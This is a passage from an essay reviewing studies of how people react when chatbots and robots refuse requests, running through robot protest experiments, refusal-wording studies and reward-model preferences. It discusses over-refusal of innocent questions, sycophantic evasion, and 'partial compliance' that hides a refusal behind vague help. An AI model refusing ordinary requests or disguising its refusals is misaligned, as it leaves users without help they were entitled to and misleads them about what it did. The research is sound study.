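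Everyone in the survey read scenarios based on real incidents and rated the psychological effect of the refusal from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 meaning neither. Users gave an average rating of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. On average, the two groups together rated the effect as slightly harmful over the first few hours (3.49) and about neutral over days or longer (4.07).

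The gap between users and professionals may be due to chance. Individual ratings varied widely, and if each person counts once, the uncertainty in the difference (its standard error) is about 0.5, larger than the difference itself. The scenarios also showed chatbots in a bad light. The researchers based them on 11 news articles and 7 social media posts, and people seldom post about refusals that went well.

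The interviews are more useful, though six users can illustrate reactions but not show how common they are. The users had volunteered, and people with a painful story have more reason to do so. They had also told chatbots about grief, illness and loneliness, so a refusal could hurt them more than it would someone who wants a product review.

None of the expectations these users described came from a voice assistant. One man had read newspaper articles about people who talked to chatbot characters, and everybody he knew had told him about their wonderful conversations with ChatGPT. Another user based their expectations on a search engine, reasoning that since Google knows a lot, AI should know everything about mental health. A woman with a disability first used ChatGPT for paperwork, then for personal matters after a parent died, and found that it mostly validated her feelings. An older man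 liked being able to talk without wondering what somebody would think of him.

The man with the enthusiastic friends was furious when ChatGPT declined to discuss something. He recalled thinking, "How dare you? You're my friend," and added that it wasn't supposed to limit their conversation. Of everyone interviewed, he sounded the most like a person who expects obedience, but he felt entitled to it from a friend rather than from a servant or an appliance. Human friends do refuse to discuss things, so he can't have learned this expectation from ordinary friendship. He may have picked it up from the articles and his friends' stories, or from the chatbot answering everything until then.

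A man who thought of his chatbot as a tool felt "kind of betrayed" when it wouldn't help him in an online conflict. He knew that he was dealing with a machine and its safety protocols, but he had assumed it was on his side. Later he accepted the refusal as legitimate, deciding that the chatbot was only trying to be safe, but he was no less disappointed and still felt that nobody could help him. His case casts doubt on the hope that clearer wording will solve the problem, because he was hurt even though he understood the refusal correctly from the start.

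Others took the refusal as an accusation. The woman with a disability said she had felt shame the first time she ran into the guardrails, at messages such as "I can't talk about that", though the wording blamed nobody. The older man had remarked that one drink now made him more tired than several had when he was young. ChatGPT or a similar system (he didn't say which) answered that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor, although he hadn't asked for advice. He felt "infantilized" and began to wonder what would happen to the things he had said, since the system no longer seemed to be on his side. He took a message about what the system couldn't do as a sign that he was under surveillance.

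Another woman used ChatGPT for spiritual guidance. When she was thinking through the ritual uses of a prayer, it told her that it couldn't break curses for her. She found this insulting and blamed Western assumptions built into the system. She said blunt refusals sounded "corporate", unlike the chatbot's normal voice. She then took her questions to Gemini. In her account, the company rule is hard to separate from the personal slight because the rule itself seemed disrespectful of her religion.

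The users the researchers quote mostly recognized safety measures as such, and spoke of guardrails, safeguards, protocols and a "safety model". The most direct evidence so far that some people take refusals for malfunctions comes from an earlier stage of the research, when the team was searching Reddit and the news for incidents. They noticed that people who didn't recognize a refusal as a safety measure often wrote that the chatbot had "stopped working", whereas those who did wrote about guardrails. The researchers give no counts, and people also write "stopped working" when a service is down.

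Experience may explain the difference between the two sets of people. Someone who has met a dozen refusals has had time to learn the pattern, and the woman who felt shame said she had come to recognize boilerplate even when the chatbot buried it in friendly paragraphs. New users may read refusals as malfunctions only until they recognize a rule behind them, rather than becoming more set in that reading with use. Nobody has followed a group of new users to find out.

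Whether users came to accept a refusal depended partly on what the chatbot offered instead. The man who had been furious later thought ChatGPT had been right to send him to professional help. He lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center. The woman with a disability distrusted crisis lines because one had checked her location and a call can bring the police to the door. She thought suggestions to take a walk outside showed ignorance of how disabled people live. The professionals saw the danger in referrals, and one said that simply giving out a crisis number could feel as if the AI were hanging up. Most of them still preferred a referral to letting a chatbot handle a crisis.

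The professionals also described what a chatbot's refusal lacks compared with a human's. One said that clients often feel upset and betrayed when she has to break confidentiality over a suicide risk, but she sees them again and can try to repair the relationship. Another would ask what a person was trying to achieve before refusing a request. Shown a case in which a user had asked where to find methamphetamine, she imagined someone whose landlord would accept the drug instead of rent. A clinician might discover that, whereas the chatbot had simply refused.

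### The comfort of "still learning"

The woman who had felt shame found a newer style of refusal more positive. Replika, a companion app, had replaced some of its blunt refusals with "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." The woman who had asked about prayer similarly suggested that a chatbot could say it makes mistakes and doesn't want them to hurt the user. From remarks like these, the researchers concluded that users prefer refusals that stress the system's limits to ones that imply the user did wrong. The quoted evidence comes from just these two people.

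Even so, the finding seems to count against the habituation claim, whose fourth premise is that people accept a refusal less readily when they take it for a malfunction. "Still learning" suggests something close to a malfunction, an unfinished product, yet it was the kinder message. In the Arena votes, people likewise punished technical refusals less than ethical ones.

Believing that Replika is still learning can comfort a user, but that user hasn't been asked to accept anything and may well return in a month expecting the limit to be gone.

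When the real reason is a rule, "still learning" is also misleading. If a chatbot told the shop owner that it was still learning to write reviews, the owner might wait for an update or try easier wording. The owner would not know that somebody had decided against fake reviews, or whom to complain to. People would also soon stop believing the excuse, because they can see that the same chatbot writes fluent praise of novels and hotels.

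Robotics researchers have raised both worries. *Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) argues that a robot should sometimes give a moral reason for refusing even when it is also unable to comply, because citing only inability may seem to condone the request. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) warns against robots that appear to accept a bad command and then never carry it out. This gives people a false idea of how the robot works, and they may stop trusting or using it once they find out. Falsely claiming inability carries much the same risk.

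But a refusal that cites limits can be honest. Replika's developers may have closed off certain topics because the app handled them badly. In mental health, a chatbot's unreliability is often the reason for the rule, so a warning that it makes mistakes could be an honest explanation. The line between "can't" and "won't" is also less sharp for machines than for people. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a person who refuses on ethical grounds could usually do the thing, whereas developers may have programmed a robot to be unable to. One could defend "I can't write fake reviews" on the same grounds, but it leaves out who made the decision and whether asking differently will help, which are the things the owner would most like to know.

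The two users seem to have wanted to avoid blame, but they didn't ask to be misled. The woman who praised Replika's wording preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, which she called camouflage, because blunt refusals let her tell when she had triggered the system. A reply such as "I don't write reviews for customers who don't exist, whoever asks" might suit her, because it states a rule openly without singling her out. *Beyond the Single Turn* did not test a reply like this.

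Its participants proposed telling people about the limits before a conversation gets personal. One clinician told every patient at the outset that she would have to act if they seemed likely to kill themselves. An assistant that has given such a warning can refer back to it when refusing, instead of making an excuse about learning, and the refusal is less likely to seem aimed at the user.

### Robots that protest

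Well before ChatGPT, researchers were testing how people react when a robot objects. In an experiment by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, participants told a small humanoid robot, a Nao, to knock over towers of colored soda cans. When they arrived, the robot was just completing the red tower. It knocked down the other towers when told to, but protested when told to knock down the red one. If the person insisted, it protested again and eventually acted distressed. After three repeated requests, it gave in and knocked the tower down. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot.

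When the robot protested against destroying the red tower and other towers were still standing, nearly everyone sent it to one of those instead. Most of those who later returned to the red tower repeated the order to destroy it, but roughly a third to a half of them gave up before the robot stopped protesting. The protests had this effect whether or not the same robot had built the tower, whether or not it looked human, and whether it spoke or wrote its objections.

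The command was harmless, since knocking over some cans wrongs nobody, yet many people let a machine talk them out of it. They would have been less likely to do so if they firmly expected machines to obey. Pity may have been a large part of the reason, and chatbots don't sob when they decline to write a review, so the finding may not apply to them. Some people may also have stopped because they thought the robot was malfunctioning. At least half of those who returned to the red tower kept going until the robot gave in.

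Briggs and Scheutz set out five conditions for a robot to accept a command. The robot should know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, and be free to do it now. The person giving the command should have the standing to give it, and the action shouldn't break any moral or social rule. Briggs and colleagues regard refusals for lack of knowledge, ability or time as uncontroversial, and think people are uneasy about refusals based on the other two conditions.

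In one demonstration, a Nao robot stood near the edge of a desk and a person told it to walk forward. It said that it couldn't because there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the order, it objected that this was unsafe. The person promised to catch it, and it walked. The refusal worked because the robot gave a reason, which told the person exactly what was missing. A chatbot that refuses without giving a reason doesn't provide that information.

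### When the command is plainly wrong

A robot that refuses a reasonable order is a nuisance, but people might welcome its refusal of a bad one. Jackson and colleagues tested how forceful a refusal should be. They showed 58 people videos in which a Pepper robot taught two students the game Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check for money in the absent student's wallet. The robot replied with either a pointed question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke that called the request wrong. Each participant watched all four combinations of request and reply.

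The researchers expected people to want a refusal that embarrassed the student in proportion to the offense, and people mostly did. They found the question about right for the hint and the rebuke about right for the wallet. They found the rebuke far too harsh for the hint, and there was weak evidence that they found the question too mild for the wallet. The robot became clearly less likable only when it rebuked the student who wanted a hint. In that case, the data fitted a drop in likability 96 times better than no change. A gentle refusal is therefore less risky when a robot can't determine how bad a request is.

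A chatbot that lectures the shop owner about fraud would make the same mistake as the robot that scolded someone over a board game, at least if the owner thinks of fake reviews as ordinary marketing. Overly stern refusals may make people feel more judged. But the robot in the study never refused by saying it was unable to comply, so the results don't show whether people would have liked it better if it had claimed not to know how to open a wallet.

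A second version of the experiment, with 118 participants, varied whether the robot and the student seemed male or female. Men liked a male-seeming robot more after it refused firmly, and liked a female-seeming one less. Siri and Alexa had female voices by default for years, so some of the resentment when an assistant refuses could come from what men expect of women. Habits formed by using the assistants would be a separate cause, and we can't tell from this experiment how much one influenced the other.

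*We Don't Ask Such Things*, by Mott, Smith and colleagues, describes a 2025 experiment with 200 people. A worker asked a robot teammate to tamper with payment codes, cheat on a task, join in bullying an absent colleague or play a prank. Participants rated the wrongness of tampering at 6.5 out of 7 and that of the prank at 3.6. The robot answered in one of four styles, two of them direct (blunt, or formal and apologetic) and two indirect (using chummy language or hints).

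People rated the direct styles better for their likely effect on the worker, at 5.2 (blunt) and 5.1 (formal) out of 7, against 4.6 for the chummy style and 4.1 for the hints. They considered the formal style the most appropriate, at 6.1. One participant complained that a hinting reply "didn't even give a yes or no". The woman who called soft refusals camouflage had much the same objection.

The seriousness of the request made little difference to how appropriate people found the robot's response. The average rating was 5.7 for payment tampering and 5.3 for the prank, which participants considered only moderately wrong. People evidently approved of a machine's objection even when the offense wasn't serious. They did think the robot was too polite about the tampering, which fits the idea that a refusal should match the offense.

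When Mott and colleagues asked what else people would want to know, about 20 brought up the robot's data or worried about who would receive it. Some asked whether the robot would report the worker to a supervisor, and others whether it had any authority over the team. So the fear of being watched is not limited to people who discuss their mental health. In a workplace, a principled refusal can make a worker fear disciplinary action, whereas nobody reports an employee because a machine lacked a function.

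Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) report the most favorable ratings of refusal in *When Robots Say No*. They asked 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, to read stories about ten risky commands given to a robot, such as an order to carry a crate loaded beyond its rated capacity. In each story the robot complied, refused with an expression of concern, or refused and suggested something safer, such as fetching a dolly. People rated their trust in the robot at 2.84 out of 7 when it complied, 6.11 when it refused with concern and 6.20 when it offered an alternative.

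A difference of more than three points on a seven-point scale is very large, and here obedience lowered trust. But the study made the choice easy. Every command was clearly dangerous, every refusal came with a reason, and the robot never refused a harmless request by mistake. Some of the refusals also mix principle with inability, since a robot that says it can't lift a crate safely is describing its own limits.

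Kuzmenko and Shvai used the ratings to build a simulation, the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, in which software agents learn when to refuse. Each agent has a trust score that changes from one step to the next:

new trust = (1 − λ) × old trust + a × (safe outcome) − b × (harm) + c × (explained refusal)

Each item in brackets is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The constants a, b and c set how much each item counts, and λ is the share of trust that fades at each step. The formula doesn't directly subtract trust for a needless refusal. In ordinary conditions, the agents refused 14 to 17 times per episode and kept trust scores of at least 0.94 out of 1. Those scores follow from the formula and aren't evidence that real people would tolerate so many refusals.

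People generally accept a machine's refusal when the command is plainly wrong and someone else gave it. But except for the tower experiment, these studies asked people to judge a stranger's request, and participants had nothing to lose by approving when a robot refused to look in someone else's wallet. The Arena votes suggest that people accept refusals less readily when they are the ones refused. The shop owner probably sees a fake review as closer to a hint in a board game than to theft.

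### A machine that gives its reasons

A 2026 proposal would make it much harder to mistake a refusal based on a rule for a malfunction. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) covers deliberate refusals, not malfunctions. The machine would check whether a task is feasible and safe, whether it breaks a law or a moral or social norm, and whether something else matters more. If it refused, it would have to say which of these was the reason and support it, so it could say it was "still learning" only if that were true. For an impossible task, it would report what it tried and what happened. For a request that breaks a norm, it would name the norm and explain why the norm exists.

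The reason also determines whether the user can insist.

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task can't be done | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to other people or the surroundings | No |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency |
| The request is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Another task or another machine takes priority | In an emergency |

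Slavkovik and colleagues would let users overrule even refusals on principle. They reason that machines extend the will of the people who use them, so a person who understands that an action breaks a norm, and accepts liability for it, should be able to make the machine do it. The machine would first have to argue against the action. In one of their examples, a passenger forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital faster.

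The U-turn is a persuasive case, but another of the paper's examples is a robot that declines to send phishing emails, and its owner could apparently override that refusal too. Yet the paper's reason for never overriding a refusal that protects bystanders is that bystanders can't consent to the risk. The people who would receive the emails can't consent either, nor can customers misled by a fake review. If the rule about bystanders covered fraud as well as physical danger, the shop owner would get a full explanation but could not insist on the review.

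An override would change what a refusal means. "I won't" would become more like "are you sure?", which is easier to hear, and a user who felt misjudged could correct the machine. The proposal comes without an experiment, so it is unknown whether people would feel less judged or would simply click through the explanation. Slavkovik and colleagues argue for machines that can say no, yet write that these machines "exist to ultimately do our bidding". They base that claim on what machines are for and don't appeal to years of using Siri.

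## How wording changes the reaction

Slavkovik and colleagues want machines to explain every refusal, but they didn't test how people would react to the explanations. Other researchers have varied the wording of chatbots' refusals and measured people's reactions. Their experiments are mainly relevant to the fifth premise, that design can change how people interpret a refusal. The experiments mostly recorded how much people liked each wording, so we can only infer what people thought had happened.

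### Four ways to decline

This line of research began with two studies in *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024). A language model turned down requests because of its technical limitations in one study and because of policies restricting its responses in the other. Participants judged four styles of denial, called baseline, factual, diverting and opinionated. The baseline was a brief denial without a reason, such as "I can't do that." If the shop owner asked for a fake review, a factual denial might add that reviews have to come from real customers, a diverting one might suggest asking customers to write some, and an opinionated one might call fake reviews dishonest.

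Participants found the baseline denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style. The baseline sounds most like Siri, so it should have had an advantage if familiarity made a refusal easier to accept. But a diverting denial gives people something to do next, and they may have liked that more than the wording.

### Five replies to one request

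In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Mingqian Zheng and colleagues adapted three of these styles and added partial compliance, in which the chatbot gives general information on the topic, leaves out the actionable detail and doesn't mention having declined anything. With full compliance for comparison, that makes five strategies. The shop owner's request might get these replies:

| Strategy | Reply to the request for a fake five-star review |
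|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't write that." |
| Explained refusal | "I can't write that, because a review from a customer who doesn't exist would mislead people choosing where to shop." |
| Redirection | "I can't write the review, but here are some ways to ask your real customers for one." |
| Partial compliance | "Good reviews tend to be short and specific. They often mention what the customer bought and how the staff treated them." |
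| Full compliance | "Such a lovely shop! I came in for a birthday card and left with presents for the whole family." |

Zheng and colleagues had 480 people in the United States each rate eight chatbot replies. Participants used four chatbots, one for each of four sensitive areas: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. With each chatbot, they chose two topics and read a prepared question on each, along with a motive to imagine having. One motive was harmless and the other harmful. For the question "How do vaccines work?", a participant might imagine being a medical student with an assignment, or writing a speech that falsely claims vaccines are useless.

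GPT-4o had written the replies in advance. In one group, the chatbots answered every harmless request in full and refused every harmful one. In the other group they did the opposite, so every refusal was a mistake. Each participant saw all four kinds of refusal once. The table gives average ratings out of 7, derived from the researchers' regression.

| Strategy | Satisfaction | Would use again | Ethically appropriate | Transparent | Frustration |
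|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.49 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.28 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 3.30 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 3.24 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 2.51 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

People preferred full compliance whatever their motive. Those with a harmful motive were only 0.33 points less satisfied with a full answer than those with a harmless one. Partial compliance was clearly the second choice. Compared with a full answer, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points, while partial compliance lowered it by 1.41, which is 59 percent less. On every other measure, partial compliance reduced the drop by at least as much.

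The comparison between direct and explained refusals is the closest to a clean test of the fifth premise, because neither kind gives the person any of what they asked for. Adding a reason raised ratings of transparency by 1.53 points, appropriateness by 0.91 and satisfaction by 0.77. People seem more willing to regard a refusal as legitimate when they know why the chatbot gave it, although Nahar and colleagues found that explanations stopped helping when refusals were frequent.

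But giving a reason restored only about a fifth of the lost satisfaction. Most of the dislike apparently comes from not getting the answer, since a reason should have helped much more if people had mainly mistaken refusals for faults. The reason is also often that the request might do harm, and some people may have felt judged by it, which would have offset part of the benefit of an explanation.

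Redirection did no better than an explanation, even though it offered something useful and participants in Wester and colleagues' study had liked the diverting style. The alternatives may have been too far from what people wanted. Zheng and colleagues' sample redirection offers general resources on a safer topic, which is a poor substitute for an answer. Helping the shop owner ask real customers for reviews would work much better, because the owner wants good reviews and may not care who writes them.

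The questions were also unusual ones to refuse. All 20 looked innocent, including requests for classic jokes and for the benefits of a balanced diet. Only the imagined motive was harmful, and the question didn't mention it. A participant who imagined planning a misleading diet advertisement would have seen a chatbot decline to say why a balanced diet is good for you. Even a "correct" refusal must often have looked like a mistake, and it was reasonable to take it for a malfunction. The study is therefore better evidence about over-refusal than about requests like the shop owner's, where the request itself shows the problem.

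### Correct and mistaken refusals

Zheng and colleagues also concluded that people with a harmful motive reacted more negatively to a correct refusal than people with a harmless motive did to a mistaken one, but their figures suggest the opposite. If their conclusion were right, resentment would have little to do with whether the refusal was fair.

The conclusion rests on a regression with separate terms for the reply, the motive, the combination of the two, and whether the reply suited the motive. The last term adds no information in this experiment because the motive and the reply already determine it. A full answer to a harmful request always counted as a mismatch, and a refusal of one never did. The regression can therefore shift effects between terms without changing how well it fits the data, so the terms for harmful motives, which Zheng and colleagues interpreted, are not informative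 on their own, and only the totals for each group are.

According to those totals, people with a harmless motive were 3.94 points less satisfied if they got a direct refusal than if they got a full answer. People with a harmful motive who were directly refused were 3.28 points below the same baseline. They were also less frustrated than people with a harmless motive, and they minded an explained refusal less (2.54 points against 3.16). With partial compliance, the motive made almost no difference to satisfaction.

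The gap was wider in people's ethical judgments. Compared with a full answer to a harmless request, a direct refusal lowered ratings of appropriateness by 3.05 points when the motive was harmless and by 1.97 when it was harmful. So people with a harmful motive found a direct refusal considerably more appropriate than people with a harmless one did, although they still disliked it. This is some evidence of acceptance, and it suggests that many of them saw the refusal as a decision, since their motive would not make a random fault more appropriate.

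Participants were only playing a part, though, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't check whether they stayed in role. Someone told to imagine running a Ponzi scheme doesn't want to run one and loses nothing when a chatbot refuses. Real fraudsters may well be less understanding about a refusal. The shop owner falls in between, with a real need for reviews and perhaps no sense of doing anything wrong.

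### What a match with expectations shows

One result looks like strong support for the habituation claim. Zheng and colleagues found that, of all the ratings they collected, how well the reply matched expectations was most closely related to people's reactions. Its effect size for satisfaction was 0.73, compared with 0.40 for how far people thought the chatbot should have complied, 0.15 for how far they thought it had complied, and zero for the motive. (Each figure is the share a rating explains of the variation left over by the other ratings, so the figures can add up to more than 1.) If satisfaction depends so heavily on expectations, people could plausibly dislike refusals because they have long been used to machines that comply.

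The researchers call this match "alignment" but use the word in two ways. It refers to the experimental condition, in which a reply is aligned if the chatbot answers a harmless request or refuses a harmful one. It also refers to participants' rating, after each reply, of how far the reply aligned "with expectations regarding how much and what information should be shared".

Only the rating had large effects. Its effect size on how appropriate people found a reply was 0.37, compared with 0.013 for the experimental condition in a separate analysis. This difference matters because the researchers controlled the condition, whereas the rating was another of the participants' opinions about a reply they had just read.

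If people rate how well a reply matched their expectations only after reading it, the rating can't show that an earlier habit caused their reaction. Two shop owners might each ask a chatbot for a fake review and get a direct refusal. The first has used Alexa for ten years and was certain the chatbot would obey. The second had no idea what would happen, but is annoyed to get nothing and decides that a decent chatbot would have written the review. Both would report a poor match with expectations and low satisfaction, even though the second owner's low match rating was a result of the annoyance.

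The question is also about how much information "should be shared", which concerns what is right or desirable more than what people predicted. Someone who has seen many refusals might correctly predict another and still say that the chatbot should have shared more. Many participants may have answered the question as if it were about whether they got what they wanted. That would explain why the answers followed satisfaction so closely, but it would also make the finding nearly true by definition.

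Zheng and colleagues suggest that models' behavior shapes people's beliefs about how models should behave. If that is right, the reply partly shapes any expectation that people rate after seeing it. To test the habituation claim, the researchers would have had to ask people what they expected before they saw anything, and which assistants they had used in the past, but they asked neither question.

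The result fits the reference-point version of the claim, but it fits equally well with the idea that people want answers.

### Whether partial compliance is honest

Partial compliance seems a strong option because people tolerate it far better than any other refusal and it still withholds the dangerous detail. But it may work by keeping people from noticing they have been refused. Zheng and colleagues call such replies deliberately vague and say they create "an illusion of compliance". In the shop owner's case, the tips about good reviews are true, but the owner can't tell from them that the chatbot has decided not to write one.

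The transparency ratings don't resolve this objection. Participants rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than an explained refusal (4.41 against 4.25), although only the explained refusal told them what the chatbot had decided and why. They were unlikely to mark a reply down for concealing something they didn't know about. They did notice that something was missing, since they rated partial compliance 1.34 points below a full answer for how far the chatbot had complied, compared with 4.18 points below for a direct refusal.

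A shop owner who asks for a review and gets writing tips may think that the chatbot misunderstood or can't write well. The owner will probably reword the request and get more tips. Partial compliance could therefore make a deliberate refusal look like a malfunction. It would also leave people expecting compliance, because they can't get used to refusals they don't recognize.

People with a real need could lose more. One of the study's questions was what to do if you meet a wild animal in a suburban area. Someone who gets a few general remarks about staying calm may assume there is nothing more to know, whereas an open refusal would at least lead them to look for advice elsewhere. The ratings can't reflect this loss, because participants never had to act on what they were told.

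There are some arguments for vague replies. Zheng and colleagues note that people often use similar tactics to be polite when an outright no would strain a relationship. A vague reply also needn't contain a false statement. If a chatbot can't tell whether a user is a medical student or an anti-vaccine speechwriter, it can give general information that would help the student without adding much to the speech.

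A vague refusal is harder to recognize from a chatbot than from a friend, however, so the comparison with human politeness is weaker than it looks. When a friend answers a request for a loan by talking about how expensive everything is, most people understand that the answer is no, because they know that the friend has the money and heard the question. Chatbots are sometimes vague for reasons other than refusing.

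*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) examined models' replies to unpopular opinions from Reddit, particularly those that took no side. The models often responded only to the least contested part of a post. For example, when a user complained of hypocrisy between political groups and mentioned hostile comments online, models answered that online discussions can become heated. The paper treats this as an evasive form of sycophancy. These replies withheld an opinion rather than dangerous information, but a user would find it just as hard to tell that the chatbot was avoiding the point.

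The chatbot could compromise by giving the same general information and saying what it left out. For example, it could tell the shop owner what good reviews have in common and add that it won't write one as an invented customer. That would answer most of the objection, and it might satisfy the user in *Beyond the Single Turn* who preferred a blunt refusal to what she called camouflage.

Zheng and colleagues didn't test such a reply. The closest they tested was redirection, in which the assistant admits it is declining and then offers related information. It left people 1.33 points less satisfied than partial compliance did. But redirection also changes the topic, so the gap combines the effects of admitting the refusal and giving less relevant help. An experiment could separate the two by adding one sentence of disclosure to otherwise identical replies. If satisfaction barely fell, developers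 would have little reason to hide the refusal. If it fell by a full point, that would be much better evidence than this study provides that people dislike refusal itself, because they would have received the same help.

### What models and reward models prefer

Zheng and colleagues also looked at which strategies chatbots used. They put 45 innocent-looking questions of their own, and 440 that look harmful but can be harmless in context, to nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Each model received every question once alone, once with a harmless motive and once with a harmful one. GPT-4o then sorted the replies into the five strategies.

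The models often answered innocent-looking questions in full when the user's motive was harmless and used various refusals when it was harmful. They refused harmful-looking questions more often. The GPT-4 models gave the most direct refusals, Claude tended to redirect, and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was the most cautious. Partial compliance, the refusal that people minded least, was less common than the other types.

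The reward models that score replies during training may be a cause. Zheng and colleagues tested five of them, plus GPT-4o acting as a judge, on the same questions and motives. Partial compliance often ranked last among the refusals. When the motive was harmful, several of the six gave direct refusals their highest score, though people liked direct refusals least. The scores also differed widely between models. For harmful-looking questions, two of the reward models ranked full compliance first regardless of the motive.

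This complicates the account of how training on preferences produces agreeable chatbots. A reward model can give high scores to agreement and still score a flat refusal above a soft evasion when a request seems dangerous. A developer who uses such a model could end up with a chatbot that flatters the shop owner's business plans but says "I can't write that" when asked to write the review. That contrast would make the refusal more jarring, whatever the owner had come to expect from using Alexa.

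Zheng and colleagues are right that the reward models' low scores for partial compliance show a gap between training and what users want, but the scores may still be justified. Reward models score replies for quality, and a deliberately vague answer is a poor one. Someone who accepts the honesty objection would want an open refusal to score higher than a hidden one, even if users were somewhat less satisfied.

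### Firmer and more moral refusals

Refusals have changed since GPT-4o wrote the replies for that experiment. Li and colleagues' 2026 taxonomy draws on pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. It classifies a reply by what the model does with the request, what reason it gives for not complying, and how it phrases the refusal. The analysis of phrasing relies on the idea of "face", the self-image that people try to maintain in front of others. A refusal threatens face by rejecting what the person wanted and by limiting what they can do. People usually soften refusals with apologies, hedges and excuses.

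Chatbots do much less of this. The 16 models declined 77 percent of the harmful requests, and 90 percent of those refusals were explicit. None contained a hedge, and only 3 percent put an explanation before the refusal. The models often criticized the request or proposed a more moral alternative. They tried to make up for refusing mainly by helping with something else, which 55 percent of refusals offered and 39 percent provided.

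OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90 percent of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0 and 4 percent. OpenAI's models also became more critical of requests and more likely to redirect people. Anthropic's models were already critical in early 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92 percent of its refusals.

The tone varied with the subject. Models showed the most sympathy in conversations about suicide and self-harm, yet about 40 percent of refusals on those subjects described the request or intention as wrong. Some expressions of concern also implied criticism. When a user asked how to paralyze someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 recommended a mental health professional in case the user was having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues argue that such advice can feel like a judgment because it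 implies that the user is ill.

The models delivered part of what the user asked for in only 4 percent of cases, but this figure isn't comparable with Zheng and colleagues' partial compliance. Li and colleagues counted a response as partial only if it contained a recognizable piece of the requested work, such as half of the fake review. They would have counted the tips about good reviews as not complying.

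Only 1 percent of the refusals gave inability as the reason, which matters for the third premise. A user who reads "I won't help deceive your customers" has little reason to think the chatbot has broken down. If wording determines how people read a refusal, users should have become less likely since 2024 to mistake refusals for malfunctions and more likely to complain about being lectured. Li and colleagues analyzed only the models' replies, so their study can't show whether either change has happened. Their prompts were also all harmful, and chatbots may decline everyday requests more gently.

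### When advice feels like an order

When people feel that someone is restricting their choices, they often become angry and want to do the forbidden thing even more. Psychologists call this reactance. It is an alternative to habituation as an explanation for why people dislike AI refusals, since they also feel it toward parents, doctors and governments.

In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) measured reactance to a chatbot's advice. They asked 158 people in the United States to imagine two situations in which they were about to ignore a recommendation. In one, a person with high blood pressure planned to eat a large fast-food meal. Participants told the chatbot their plan, and it tried to change their mind in one of three styles. The direct chatbot told them what they should and shouldn't do, while the polite one asked whether they had considered something else. The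 third let its disapproval slip and then corrected itself, with plenty of "um" and "I mean".

| Reaction (average out of 7) | Direct | Polite | Slip and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

After direct advice, 52 percent of responses described no effect on the person's plans, and 11 percent said they would do as the chatbot suggested. After polite advice, 27 percent described no effect and 33 percent said they would follow the suggestion. One participant who received direct advice wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct." Another objected to having "a technological parent". Many people found the polite chatbot bland, and some found it patronizing.

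None of these chatbots refused a request. Participants were still free to choose the burger, yet a sentence of advice made some of them feel pressured. A refusal also takes away an option, so it might provoke a stronger reaction. But anger was low on average even after direct advice, perhaps because participants weren't choosing a meal they would actually eat.

Disapproval seems to matter more than how softly a chatbot expresses it. The hesitant chatbot retracted its criticism at once, but people felt it threatened their freedom as much as the direct one did. Apologizing before giving a moral reason may help just as little. Zappavigna found that chatbot refusals combine apologies with moral reasons, so users may have lost less than it seems from the decline in apologies that Li and colleagues report.

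These results appear to conflict with those of Mott and colleagues, whose participants preferred direct refusals from a robot to hints, but the two kinds of directness differ. A chatbot can state clearly what it won't do ("I won't write a fake review") without also telling the owner how to behave ("You shouldn't post fake reviews"), and reactance is a reason to leave out the instruction. Nobody has yet compared the two sentences as replies to the same request.

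Softening a refusal with "can't" may not help much either. Cox and colleagues cite earlier research on how people turn down friends, which found that words such as "can" and "could" seemed polite but didn't necessarily stop the friend from asking again. Those friends had no reason to suspect a malfunction, so a shop owner who rewords a request after a chatbot says "I can't help with that" doesn't necessarily think the chatbot is broken.

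The reactance explanation still leaves some room for habituation. People feel reactance when they lose a freedom they believed they had, and habit could be one source of that belief. A shop owner whose assistants have never objected to anything may have come to see the use of a machine as entirely a personal choice. One participant expressed a similar view about being questioned over a purchase, writing, "I did not need a lesson on spending". But someone with no experience of assistants might feel the same about a talking cash machine. To find out whether habit adds anything, researchers would have to compare reactance in people with different histories of using assistants, which Cox and colleagues didn't record.

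## Repeated refusals and trust in the system

A shop owner can be annoyed when a chatbot won't write a fake review and still rely on it for everything else. The experiments on wording mostly measured this annoyance. The fourth premise, that reading a refusal as a malfunction lowers acceptance and trust, also concerns what happens after the refusal. Testing it requires studies in which people see a system refuse and then judge the system as a whole or decide whether to follow its advice.

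### Eighteen questions

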